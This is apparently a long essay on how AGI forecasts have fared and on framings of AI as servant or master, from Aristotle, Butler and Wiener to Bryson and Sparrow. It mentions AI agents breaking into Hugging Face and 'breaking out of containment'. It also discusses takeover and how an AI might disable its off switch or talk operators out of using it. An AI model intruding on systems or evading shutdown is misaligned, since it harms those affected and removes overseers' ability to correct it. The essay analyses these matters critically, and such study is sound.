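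People who own no shares in AI companies can still benefit from their claims about AI. Yudkowsky and Soares sell books and run an institute that depends on donors, and O'Sullivan argues that wealthy philanthropists have drawn young researchers towards existential risk by paying for work on it. Critics of AI also write books and host podcasts. If any gain disqualified a person's claims, hardly anyone could comment on AI. But the sums differ enormously, so it is reasonable to discount the claims of a founder selling part of a $1.75 billion block of shares more heavily than those of an author collecting royalties.

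A more serious difficulty is that these witnesses learned from one another. Many of them have read Bostrom, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reached it independently. They also speak mainly about the danger of superintelligence and much less about when it will arrive. Hinton has studied neural networks for longer than most AI companies have existed, but according to Samrat X and Sharma, he added after his remark about the 10% that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate."

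## How past predictions about AI have turned out

Sceptics often answer the claim that AGI is near by pointing out that experts have been making it since the 1960s. Herbert Simon, who helped write some of the first AI programs and later won a Nobel Prize in economics, predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a person can do. In 1970 Life magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, a founder of the AI laboratory at MIT, as expecting a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. Minsky later disputed the quotation, but he had written in a 1967 book that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation.

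Some early forecasts came true, but much later than predicted. In 1958 Simon and his colleague Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. A computer first beat the reigning champion in a match in 1997, about 29 years after their deadline.

These failures are a good reason to start with low odds for any particular date, but a much weaker reason to think that AGI will never come. If somebody had predicted every year since 1956 that AGI would arrive within 20 years, the fifty predictions made up to 2005 would all have failed by now. If AGI then arrived in 2030, every prediction made from 2010 onwards would turn out to be right, but on the day before it arrived the record would still contain only failures, just as it would if AGI were impossible.

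Simon was wrong because he extrapolated from programs that proved theorems in logic and solved puzzles. These tasks are hard for people, but they have explicit rules and need no eyesight or common sense, unlike most work. Someone who infers from high test scores that AI will soon do most jobs may be repeating his mistake. However, current models handle ordinary language and thousands of unrelated tasks, which no program could do in 1965, so we can't judge today's predictions from the old failures without also looking at how recent forecasts have turned out.

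### Forecasters who expected too little

In 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters, people with outstanding records of predicting world events, took part in a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity. One question was when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. AI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters had given this a probability of 2.3%, and experts 8.6%.

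One surprise proves little, since things with a 2.3% chance do sometimes happen. But both groups also underestimated language models on three other tests, and superforecasters were further off each time. Across the four questions, superforecasters gave what happened an average probability of 9.7%, while experts gave it 24.6%. Together, the results would favour the experts by about 65 to one if the questions were independent, but the same improvement in language models lay behind all four, so the true figure is a good deal lower.

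The forecasters overestimated progress in some other technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was, and they overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air by a factor of more than 30. Across the 38 questions decided so far, the two groups were about equally accurate, and neither group's individual forecasters beat a simple rule that extended the current trend.

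Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed 18 months of more recent forecasts. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Todd had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, so the result suits him, but he also reports his own errors. He expected AI to score 32% on the FrontierMath problems by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count it had passed $100 billion in July.

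The error on revenue was smaller than the one on mathematics. It had probably grown by December, though, since Anthropic's revenue alone was running at $81 billion a year around the time of its IPO. Todd may have erred in the opposite direction, with a median forecast of $225 billion for the leading developers.

Of the predictions Todd reviewed, professional researchers made the least accurate. More than 1,000 of them were asked in a December 2024 survey when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and their median answer was about 2054. AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026 and helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November, about 28 years before the median forecast. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

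Todd gives two reasons for his mistakes. AI progress sped up in 2024, and he forecast a rate between the old trend and the new one when he should have trusted the new one. He also misjudged how test scores rise. When a model improves steadily, a jump from 2% to 4% may represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%, so scores on a test can stay very low for years and then approach the maximum within months.

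### A story that mostly came true

Long before *AI 2027*, Daniel Kokotajlo wrote a similar scenario on his own, *What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021). It started from the technology of August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, and described what would plausibly happen each year. He expected programs that predict text to become chatbots, then to write "notes to self" before answering, and then to work in "bureaucracies" of many cooperating models. Reasoning models and AI agents developed in roughly this way. He also expected 2026 to be the year of the AI assistant.

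*Evaluating What 2026 Looks Like So Far* (2025) picked out 35 predictions for 2022 to 2024 from the story *What 2026 Looks Like* and judged 19 of them completely correct. The count is rough, because the grader spent about an hour and relied mostly on intuition. It is still impressive, since the story's author never expected every detail to come true.

Kokotajlo discussed his mistakes with Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. He had expected a flood of AI propaganda and an internet split into separate ideological camps, and he accepts that he was probably wrong about both. He also expected new chip factories too soon. But he did not always overestimate AI. He had said that it would not yet be adding to economic growth in 2026, and he had expected hundreds of millions of regular chatbot users when there turned out to be more than a billion.

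The AI 2027 scenario has so far predicted faster progress than has occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress was happening at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later revised to about 75%. At a constant 75%, a year of progress in the scenario would take 16 months. Coding scores were lower than predicted, while OpenAI's revenue was slightly higher, at about $20 billion a year. Many readers took the scenario for science fiction, but its revenue prediction was closer than most ordinary forecasts.

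### Dates that developers missed

Several prominent developers have made predictions that did not come true by the dates they gave. Elon Musk, who founded xAI, said in 2024 that AI would be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025. In March 2025, Amodei said AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Kokotajlo told Collier that Amodei and a few other people he knew at OpenAI and Anthropic had also been too optimistic about reaching AGI by now.

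AI Forecast Ledger (2026), a website that grades well-known predictions, had settled five by September 2026 and counted four as failures. Three of these are Musk's forecast, Amodei's forecast and Altman's suggestion that agents might join the workforce in 2025. The fourth is Geoffrey Hinton's advice in 2016 to stop training radiologists, because AI would outperform them within five years. The only success is the prediction of the Olympiad gold medal.

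Only one in five of the website's predictions succeeded, whereas Todd found that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. The results differ partly because the website selects the loudest predictions, which tend to be the most extreme, and partly because it counts even a narrow miss as a failure, while Todd considers how late the event was. He suggests that someone who expected leaders' six-month predictions to come true in six to 18 months would have done quite well. Amodei's forecast about code fits this pattern fairly well for the leading developers, where AI now writes most of the code, though not for the whole software industry. Hinton's forecast fits much less well.

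| Prediction | Forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold by 2025 (superforecasters, 2022) | 2.3% chance | Reached in July 2025 | Too slow |
| Famous mathematics problem solved (researchers, 2024) | About 2054 | September 2026 | Too slow |
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 (Todd, 2025) | 32% | 94% by September 2026 | Too slow |
| OpenAI and Anthropic revenue, end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $90 billion a year | $100 billion by July 2026 | Too slow |
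| SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, mid-2025 (*AI 2027*) | 85% | 74.5% | Too fast |
| AI writes 90% of code by September 2025 (Amodei) | Expected | Did not happen across the industry | Too fast |
| AI smarter than any human by end of 2025 (Musk) | Expected | Did not happen | Too fast |

### What researchers believed in early 2025

Sceptics still cite a survey published in March 2025 by a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading scientific society in the field. In it, 76% of the AI researchers surveyed doubted that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. Their doubt was respectable at the time.

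Since then AI has gone from failing most of FrontierMath to solving nearly all of it, and agents have gone from completing tasks of about an hour to tasks of about a day. These advances do not strictly refute the 76%. Todd attributes progress to four things: larger initial training runs, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), more computing time per answer, and software that lets models act as agents. A respondent who took "scaling up current approaches" to mean only the first of these could say the other three were what had been missing. The advances are harder to reconcile with the answer of a respondent who counted all four as current approaches in early 2025.

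The survey is now weak evidence that AGI is far off. Its respondents came from much the same profession as those who predicted that a famous mathematics problem would be solved in 2054, and they answered before most of the progress that a forecaster would now consider. A new survey might find that most researchers still doubt that current methods are enough, but the old one is not a good reason to assume so.

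### Longer tasks and ordinary productivity

The best-known measure of what AI agents can do is the time horizon, which METR introduced in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025). METR timed skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, then ran AI models on the same tasks and worked out how each model's success rate fell as the tasks got longer. A model's time horizon is the task length, measured by how long the task takes skilled people, at which its success rate falls to 50%.

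The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that it was up to 27 hours for the best public models in November 2026, and that it was doubling about every 3.6 months.

A horizon of 27 hours means that the AI fails half the time on well-defined tasks of that length, not that it can replace an employee for three days. Horizons at higher success rates are much shorter. Todd reports that the best model in April 2026 reached three hours at 80%. Models also do worse on work that calls for judgment, which METR's newer tests include. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful.

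The growth rate of AI time horizons is more trustworthy than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks and found that doubling times changed by less than 10%, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and found that going from three minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

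*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) is closer to paid work, testing AI agents on real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and product design. Evaluators judged whether a client would find the result at least as good as a professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects in October 2025. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). A sceptic who said in 2025 that AI could do hardly any real freelance work was right, but the claim no longer holds.

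Productivity has changed far less. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, at the low end of its range over the previous two years. This figure covers the months before Fable 5.2 came out, but agents had already been improving quickly for more than a year.

Studies of software development, where AI is strongest, may help explain the gap. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Code changes per developer doubled, and the firm reversed no larger a share of them than before. But Demirer, Musolff and Yang (described by MIT Sloan in *AI boosts worker productivity*, 2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% and software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not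 rise to match.

A gap of this size can arise when AI speeds up only part of the work. Suppose that writing code takes a third of the time needed to release a program, and that deciding what to build, reviewing, testing and other tasks take the rest. If AI makes the coding 2.8 times as fast (a rise of 180%), the whole process becomes only about 27% faster. Even instant coding would make it just 50% faster. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect such a gap, since they think that adopters have to reorganise their work before a technology raises productivity. But the limit would rise if AI also took over the reviewing and testing, so slow productivity growth in 2026 is weak evidence about growth in 2030.

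Some people who expected rapid AI progress did not expect it to speed up economic growth right away. Kokotajlo predicted in 2021 that AI would not yet be raising growth in 2026, and Todd wrote in 2025 that most of the economy would probably carry on as normal for a while. Slow growth counts against anyone who expected better models to change the whole economy at once.

### Traps in keeping score

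When a prediction's threshold is vague, both sides can claim the same result. Altman's remark about agents joining the workforce was wrong if it required a large effect on companies' output. It looks better if it required only that companies pay for agents that do useful work, because by September 2025 Anthropic's coding agent was bringing in more than $500 million a year. The 2022 tournament's organisers avoided this problem by naming a judge. One of their questions is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by 2030 that AGI exists. That gives the question a clear answer, although Bostrom could be wrong about AGI. Superforecasters put the chance that he will have affirmed it at 1%, and experts put it at 9%.

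People also forget their earlier doubts about AI. Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, recalls that twenty years ago sceptical computer scientists, himself included, would have agreed to start panicking once AI agents broke out of containment and solved Millennium problems. He is impatient with people who now say that nobody ever doubted such things and set a new condition for panicking. Enthusiasts' memories can be selective too. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander writes that Kokotajlo "got it all right" in his 2021 scenario, and only then lists the exceptions. Alexander helped write *AI 2027*, so he had a reason to admire its predecessor.

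Sceptics' forecasts deserve the same scrutiny but get less of it, because a prediction that something will not work seldom comes with a date. In *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?*, Luu checked the claims of Zitron, a widely cited critic. In November 2024 Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company". Its revenue rose 22% in 2025 and was up 30% in the first half of 2026. This shows that the company wasn't dying, but not that its spending on AI was wise.

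The test behind a forecast can also change before the forecast is checked. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, predicted that the best time horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March a new model had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called her forecast much too conservative and guessed that the year-end figure would exceed 100 hours. METR's November figure was 27 hours, close to her January forecast and far below her revised one, but METR had added longer and harder tasks in the meantime, so the November figure is not strictly comparable with the earlier ones. Cotra had warned of this problem. She had also warned that the idea of a time horizon may break down for very long projects, which are often bundles of shorter tasks that several people could do at once.

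The biggest mistake is to treat performance on a benchmark as performance on real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared time horizons estimated from benchmark scores with data that OpenAI and Google published on their own use of AI in research. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of this gap may come from Naam's method, which converts a general capability score into hours, but the error would have to be very large to explain all of it. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six leading models met the standard that the research group Epoch AI sets for its own employees.

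Inconsistency explains part of the difference. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), by Kelly and colleagues at Google, contains 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of them correctly on a single try. The average fell to 86% when a model had to be right on every repeated attempt and every slightly altered version of a question. Nearly three quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading images, so interpreting images, which Simon's programs couldn't do at all, is still a weak point. Small error rates also add up over a long job. An agent that gets each step right 97% of the time will complete 20 independent steps without a mistake only 54% of the time, unless it corrects its errors.

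### What a good record is worth

A forecaster's record, good or bad, doesn't settle whether a new forecast is right. The Forecasting Research Institute found no significant correlation between how accurate experts and superforecasters were on the questions decided so far and what they believed about long-term dangers such as human extinction. Being right about the Olympiad is therefore not a good reason to accept someone's estimate of the danger from superintelligence.

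Kokotajlo's record is more relevant to his own later scenario, *AI 2027*, because he used the same method for both scenarios. Asked how much the record should raise people's confidence in *AI 2027*, he answered "certainly not zero, but not infinite either". The earlier scenario depended on text predictors becoming chatbots and then agents. *AI 2027* depends on several further changes, including an intelligence explosion, and each could fail to happen or take much longer than he expects.

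Kokotajlo's successes were also mostly technical. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, points out that his forecasts about politics and culture mostly failed, and that *AI 2027* repeats the pattern. In its scenario, China brings its AI developers under central control by mid-2026, but DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete with one another. Nardo expects politics and culture to increasingly influence how AI turns out. Extrapolating trends worked well for test scores, but it cannot predict whether the United States and China will negotiate or how voters will respond if AI takes their jobs.

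## Future AI as master or servant

Forecasters disagree about when AGI will arrive, but many expect that people will then either give the machines orders or take orders from them. This idea is more than two thousand years old, and it still influences what people fear from AI and what they ask of it.

### From Aristotle to Minsky

In *Politics*, written in the fourth century BC, Aristotle called a slave "an animated instrument". He imagined tools that did their work on command, or that anticipated what their master wanted. If shuttles could weave and lyres could play by themselves, he reasoned, builders would need no servants and masters would need no slaves. He used the example to explain how households worked. His comparison of slaves to tools leaves out that slaves resist, as Spartacus did when he led a revolt against Rome. A tool that anticipates its master's wishes also has to understand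 them, and later writers found this much more worrying than a tool that works by itself.

An article in The Conversation traces the idea of the artificial servant from the golden handmaids of the Greek god Hephaestus to American advertising. In the 1950s, one advertiser promised that everybody would have personal slaves again by 1965, and told readers not to be alarmed because the slaves would be robots.

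Samuel Butler, then a sheep farmer in New Zealand, predicted that machines would become people's masters. He made the argument in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to The Press of Christchurch in June 1863. People keep making the machines that serve them best, he wrote, so usefulness to people shapes machines as natural selection shapes animals. People would eventually be to machines what horses and dogs are to people. He expected the machines to be kind, because they would need people to feed them, repair them and build new ones. He also thought they would not need to revolt, since more people every day were already spending their lives tending them. Butler recommended destroying every machine immediately, and added that if this was impossible, the servitude had already begun.

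Butler was at least half joking, since he also assured readers that people's use of meat had made animals happier. Nine years later, in his satirical novel *Erewhon*, he put the choice more soberly. In the novel, the population had grown so much with the help of machines that giving them up would cause great suffering, and many people seemed ready to accept the position of a horse or a dog because they might be better off under the machines.

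The word "robot" comes from Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) and derives from the Czech *robota*, meaning forced labour. Čapek's robots are made of synthetic organic matter and look human. Their owners first use them as workers, then governments arm them as soldiers, and eventually the robots kill almost everyone.

Alan Turing, the mathematician who helped found computer science, discussed the prospect in two talks around 1951. In one he said even if people could keep thinking machines subservient, perhaps "by turning off the power at strategic moments", they would feel greatly humbled as a species. In the other he said people should expect machines to take control at some stage, and cited *Erewhon*. Scholars disagree about how serious he was, but he clearly enjoyed teasing intellectuals who were afraid of losing their jobs.

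*Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) seriously compares intelligent machines to slaves. Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, knew of draughts programs that could beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play. He thought that slave owners want both intelligence, so that the slave can help them, and obedience, but cannot have both in full. He suggested that a clever Greek philosopher enslaved by a duller Roman must often have steered his master instead of obeying him.

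Wiener also worried about machines that obey too literally. In W. W. Jacobs's story *The Monkey's Paw*, a man wishes for £200 and receives it as consolation for his son's death in a factory accident. In Wiener's own example, the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum production and goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsold bottles before he learns he should have stopped it.

Marvin Minsky gave the best-known version of the idea that AI could become our master. In the 1970 *Life* article that contained his disputed forecast of AGI, he said that people might never get control back from computers and added, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets."

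In most of these stories, somebody acquires a servant that works so well that the owner stops supervising it and eventually can't. But the servant can become the master in quite different ways. Čapek's robots rebel. Butler's machines have no desires and take over because people come to depend on them, while Wiener's may ruin their owners by doing exactly as they were told. Better treatment might prevent a rebellion, but it wouldn't prevent the harm caused by following instructions exactly.

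Stories of AI rebellion may dominate because they make the best films. Gregory Hampton, who teaches literature at Howard University, suggests another reason in an interview with Molinsky for the podcast episode *The Robot Uprising*. He finds that American robot stories follow the narratives of escaped slaves, moving from suffering to a moment of enlightenment and then to a plot to escape or destroy the master. The takeover Yudkowsky and Soares predict has no such moment of enlightenment, because their superintelligence does not resent anybody.

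### Seven roles for an AI

"Master" and "servant" are too crude to describe what developers are proposing. Writers describe at least seven roles for AI, which differ mainly in who sets the goals and who can refuse. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* popularized three of them: the oracle, the genie and the sovereign.

A city council that wants AI to deal with its traffic could use it in several roles. A tool calculates the timing of one set of lights when an engineer asks. A servant takes on whatever jobs the council gives it and works out how to do them. An oracle only answers questions, so it might recommend closing a bridge, but somebody else has to close it. A genie carries out a command, such as cutting journey times by a tenth, by means it chooses, and then waits for the next one. A sovereign has a standing mandate to keep the city moving and needs no further commands. A guardian looks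 after residents' welfare as it understands it, and might stop them from driving when they are tired. A partner works out the plan with the council.

| Role | Who sets the goals | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | The user, each time | The user; a tool can break but cannot object |
| Servant | Its owner or employer | The owner; the servant could, but its job is to obey |
| Oracle | Whoever asks the question | Anyone who decides not to follow the answer |
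| Genie | Whoever gives the command | The user beforehand, though perhaps not once it has started |
| Sovereign | Whoever wrote its mandate | The AI; people only if the mandate allows it |
| Guardian | The AI, on people's behalf | People can object, but the AI decides whether to listen |
| Partner | Both sides | Both sides |

An AI's role can change even if its software doesn't. The council's oracle becomes a sovereign in practice if the council follows every recommendation because nobody on its staff understands traffic any more.

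Leading developers mostly promise servants, although they avoid the word. In July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, described a "personal superintelligence" that would help users pursue their own goals and become the people they aspire to be. The second aim is closer to a guardian's role, because the AI would have to judge which of a user's wishes to encourage. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, prefers "humanist superintelligence", by which he means AI that always serves people and has deliberate limits on its autonomy. His description is closer to a tool than Zuckerberg's is.

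Anthropic's position is the hardest to classify. In January 2026 it published a constitution for Claude, which describes the character and values it wants its models to have. Anthropic wants Claude to help people much as a good employee would, and it allows Claude to refuse work that seems seriously wrong, even when the request comes from Anthropic. But it does not want Claude to deceive or sabotage people with legitimate authority who try to pause or retrain it. This is one answer to Wiener's problem of the intelligent slave, because it gives up complete subservience but preserves people's ability to stop or correct Claude, which matters most if something goes wrong. Anthropic concedes that the comparison with an employee is imperfect, since Claude earns no wages and cannot quit as a person can.

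### "Servants you own"

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson thinks people should be much blunter about ownership. In the 1990s she worked at MIT on a humanoid robot with a head, a torso and cameras for eyes. The robot did not function, but visitors kept telling her that it would be unethical to unplug it.

Bryson (2010), in *Robots Should Be Slaves*, tried to dissuade people from this idea. By "slaves" she meant "servants you own", as opposed to people you own. Her four main claims were that servants are useful as long as nobody dehumanises anyone, that a robot can be a servant without being a person, that people may rightly own robots, and that it would be wrong to let owners think their robots are persons.

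Her last claim is mainly about responsibility. People build robots and determine their goals, directly or indirectly, so people are responsible for what robots do. An army that blames an autonomous weapon for a killing is using the machine as an excuse, and Bryson compares this to blaming only the privates for the abuses at Abu Ghraib, the American-run prison in Iraq. A less dramatic example is a train to the airport that fails to stop at an unstaffed station at six on a Sunday morning. Nobody is there to apologise or order a taxi, and the railway company has lowered its standard of service to what its machines can do. She also worries that people will give robots the limited time and affection they could give one another.

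Bryson therefore puts the main duty on builders, who must make robots to which owners have no obligations. A robot's memories should be backed up elsewhere and its body should be easy to replace, so that nobody hesitates to save a person from a fire instead of a robot. It should also resemble a person as little as possible. Today's chatbots are easy to replace, since a company can run another copy of the same model, but they resemble people more than Bryson recommends because companies train them to converse like people.

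Bryson's premise that people determine a robot's goals was easier to accept in 2010, when programmers wrote more of a robot's behaviour by hand. Developers now train models on enormous amounts of data and cannot fully predict how they will behave. It is hard to argue that OpenAI chose, in any ordinary sense, for its agents to break into Hugging Face in July 2026. But Bryson's point about responsibility still holds, because a company that releases a machine it cannot predict is answerable for what the machine does, just as the owner of a dangerous dog is answerable for the dog.

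Other critics dispute her assumption that robots will not be persons. The philosopher Steve Petersen thinks that artificial people with the same moral standing as human beings are possible. Some work may require human-level intelligence, and if a machine with such intelligence deserves equal moral consideration, owning it looks like slavery in the ordinary sense. Petersen does not draw that conclusion. He defends building artificial people who want to serve, arguing that they would have no earlier wishes to override. Many readers will find this more disturbing than reassuring, since breeding contented slaves would not make a slaveholder innocent.

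Bryson agrees that nobody should own a being with moral standing, and concludes that nobody should build one. In *Patiency Is Not a Virtue*, she makes the point without the word "slave": "We are therefore obliged not to build AI we are obliged to." She argues there that the standing of AI is for societies to decide, not for scientists to discover, because people design both their machines and their ethics. Her argument is persuasive about what to build but less so about a machine that already exists, because whether something suffers does not depend on what a society believes. Slave-owning societies also constructed an ethics in which their slaves hardly counted. Under Bryson's rule, a developer who accidentally created a suffering machine would have done wrong, but the rule does not establish what anyone would then owe the machine.

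Hampton's objection applies even if no robot ever feels anything. He expects people who treat a thing as a slave to develop some of the habits of slaveholders. In a more specific prediction, the journalist Erik Sofge told Molinsky that human drivers will cut off self-driving cars because they know the cars will always give way. Neither offered evidence that people who bully machines would also bully other people, and somebody would have to study robot owners to find out.

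Bryson has largely conceded the objection to her wording. In *clones should not be slaves*, Bryson (2015) explains that she had assumed everyone rejects human slavery, and had thought the word "slave" would emphasise that robots are not human. She came to see that nobody can use the word without invoking its human history, and she stopped using the line in talks. She also distinguished her robots from Čapek's, which she regards as modified clones that it would be wrong to own. In a note added in 2021, she wrote that the metaphor might now seem insane, but that electrical engineers had long called components "master" and "slave", a habit they were beginning to reconsider.

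### Why a kind master is still a master

Bryson wants to make sure that people stay in charge. In *Friendly AI will still be our master*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2023) argues that losing control to machines would be a disaster even if the machines were kind. The paper opens with Minsky's remark about pets.

Sparrow's first premise is that freedom requires the absence of domination. He takes the idea from Philip Pettit, the leading modern philosopher of republicanism, a tradition that treats freedom as a secure status among equals. For Pettit, one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other is in a position to make, even if it never does. Interference is arbitrary when the powerful party may act as it pleases, without having to consider the interests and opinions of those affected. A tax in a working democracy is interference but not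 domination, because citizens can contest it and remove the government. An employer who can sack people on a whim dominates them even while he treats them well.

Sparrow's second premise is that a superintelligence could interfere in human affairs and people could not stop it. He borrows this from the researchers he criticises, who worry about making AI friendly because they doubt that anyone could restrain it. He says he struggles to form an opinion on whether superintelligence will arrive, so his argument is conditional on its arrival.

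The third premise is that friendliness changes what an AI wants but not how much power it has. A friendly superintelligence would refrain from harming people only because it did not want to harm them, so people would live at its mercy and be unfree. Sparrow concludes that anyone who takes superintelligence seriously has strong reason to halt the research that might produce it.

One possible answer is that the AI could ask people what they want and carry out their decisions, like a civil service with no policies of its own. Sparrow replies that a government is compatible with freedom only if it must stop when it fails to convince its citizens, and that their ability to overthrow it is what finally guarantees this. He maintains that an AI that could harm people if it wanted to would dominate them even if engineers could guarantee that it would never want to act against them, though he admits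 that this case pushes intuitions about freedom to their limits. To avoid this, the AI's design would have to make the wish itself impossible. He doubts that anyone could achieve this, and points out that fixed motives would be dangerous if the designers had got them slightly wrong.

Sparrow suspects that researchers neglect domination partly because powerful technology companies and their founders fund much of the research. This is another argument from interest, and it cannot show that the researchers are wrong. Yudkowsky, whose early work on friendly AI Sparrow cites, also wants the research halted, but his reason is that he fears everyone will die, not that people will live as pets.

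### The slaveholder and the off switch

A kindly slaveholder is the obvious test of Sparrow's first premise. Almost nobody believes that a slave is free because her master has never given her an unwelcome order, yet she would be if freedom only meant that nobody was interfering. This judgement is partly about risk. If there is a 1% chance each year that the master turns cruel, the chance that he does so within 40 years is about 33%. Even if he were certain to stay kind, she would still live by his permission and have good reason to study his moods.

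The comparison with slavery does not fit AI perfectly, however. A slaveholder wrongs the slave by seizing power over an equal, whereas people would have built the superintelligence themselves, perhaps to look after them. It would not sell them, beat them or make them work. Parents also have great power over small children without enslaving them, though this seems acceptable largely because the children will grow up. Permanent guardianship over adults is harder to defend. Sparrow therefore gives good reason to think that people would lose something important under a benevolent superintelligence, but "slaves" suggests a worse condition than his argument establishes. Bryson had the same problem with the word.

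Sparrow allows that there might be circumstances in which people should agree to become AI's pets. A patient with a fatal disease that only a superintelligence could cure might gladly agree. But nobody can make that choice only for themselves, because a superintelligence that nobody can restrain has power over everyone, including people who would have refused.

If people can switch the AI off, Sparrow's second premise fails, and so does his conclusion that the AI dominates them. They might still feel humbled by a machine much cleverer than they are, as Turing remarked, but that is different from being at its mercy.

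The switch has to work in practice, though. The AI must not be able to disable it or talk its operators out of using it, and the operators must know when to use it. Wiener compared people who run fast machines to patients with ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who fall over because they cannot sense their body's position. People must also be able to live without the machines, because a population that would starve without them would not dare to switch them off. Butler saw this difficulty in 1863.

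Citizens of stable democracies already live alongside an army that could overpower them. It does not usually become their master, partly because soldiers can refuse to fire on their neighbours and depend on the public for pay and supplies. A superintelligence running as millions of copies of one model might have no such internal opposition. Different AI systems under different owners could restrain one another, unless they found reasons to cooperate.

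### Who holds the switch

Someone has to control even a perfect switch. If one company's executives control a superintelligence that always obeys them, they can use it to interfere in other people's lives at will, which makes them the masters by Pettit's definition. In one ending of *AI 2027*, a small group of people keeps control of superintelligence. That ending is better than extinction, but on Sparrow's premises everyone outside the group would still be dominated.

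The master-and-servant picture hides this because it refers to humanity as "we", as if everyone would give the same orders. A landlord and a tenant who each send an AI to negotiate the rent want different results. Even a single product can have several masters. Anthropic's constitution gives different degrees of trust to Anthropic, to the businesses that build on Claude and to the people who use it. Meta promises superintelligence that serves its users' goals but earns nearly all its money from advertisers, whose goals are different.

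Bryson has moved towards this problem in her recent work. *Do We Collaborate With What We Design?* (2025), which she wrote with Katie Evans and Scott Robbins, rejects the idea that people and machines are collaborators. They argue that an AI may have great freedom in choosing its means, but at least one human always chooses its ends, and that person's interests may differ from the user's. A user who thinks of a chatbot as a partner may therefore forget to ask who set its goals. This is a sound warning about commercial products, but "always" seems too strong for systems whose training can produce aims that nobody chose.

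Picturing AI as a master or servant can also make people overlook workers. The Conversation describes a customer who assumed that software was writing a pizza company's online replies, when a low-paid person was typing them. That worker was being treated as a servant.

The dangers people see in AI depend on whom they distrust. *Unknown Future, Repeated Present* (Simeone, 2022) compares Bostrom with Luciano Floridi, a philosopher of information who considers superintelligence too implausible to discuss seriously, and finds that Bostrom fears unchecked technology, while Floridi fears unchecked human failings. Both fears can be justified. An owner can use an obedient AI to gain power over other people and then lose control of the AI. Gaining that power may make losing control more likely if the owner removes everyone who could have objected.

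People and AI could also divide authority so that neither rules everything. Butler's letter to The Press described people and machines as dependent on each other, although he predicted that the machines would win. Human institutions often divide authority. A judge can overrule a minister but cannot command the army, and an auditor can refuse to approve accounts but cannot write them. People could similarly let an AI veto unsafe changes to a power grid without letting it set prices or choose who gets electricity. This only works if the AI stays within its limits, which depends on engineering as well as law.

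### Control without the metaphor

An engineer can test whether a system stops when told to without deciding whether it is a slave, a partner or a god. As a practical remedy for the genie, Wiener wrote that people who cannot intervene in time had better be sure that the purpose they give the machine is the one they really want and "not merely a colorful imitation of it". If they are not sure, they need accurate information and enough time to intervene.

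The shortage of time has worsened since 1960. Amodei puts the speed of powerful AI at up to a hundred times human speed. At the top of that range, an AI does nearly 17 hours of human work while its supervisor spends ten minutes checking something. Developers can make it wait for approval before serious steps, but each pause loses some of the speed customers pay for. They can also have other AI systems do the checking, but then somebody has to know that those systems are reliable.

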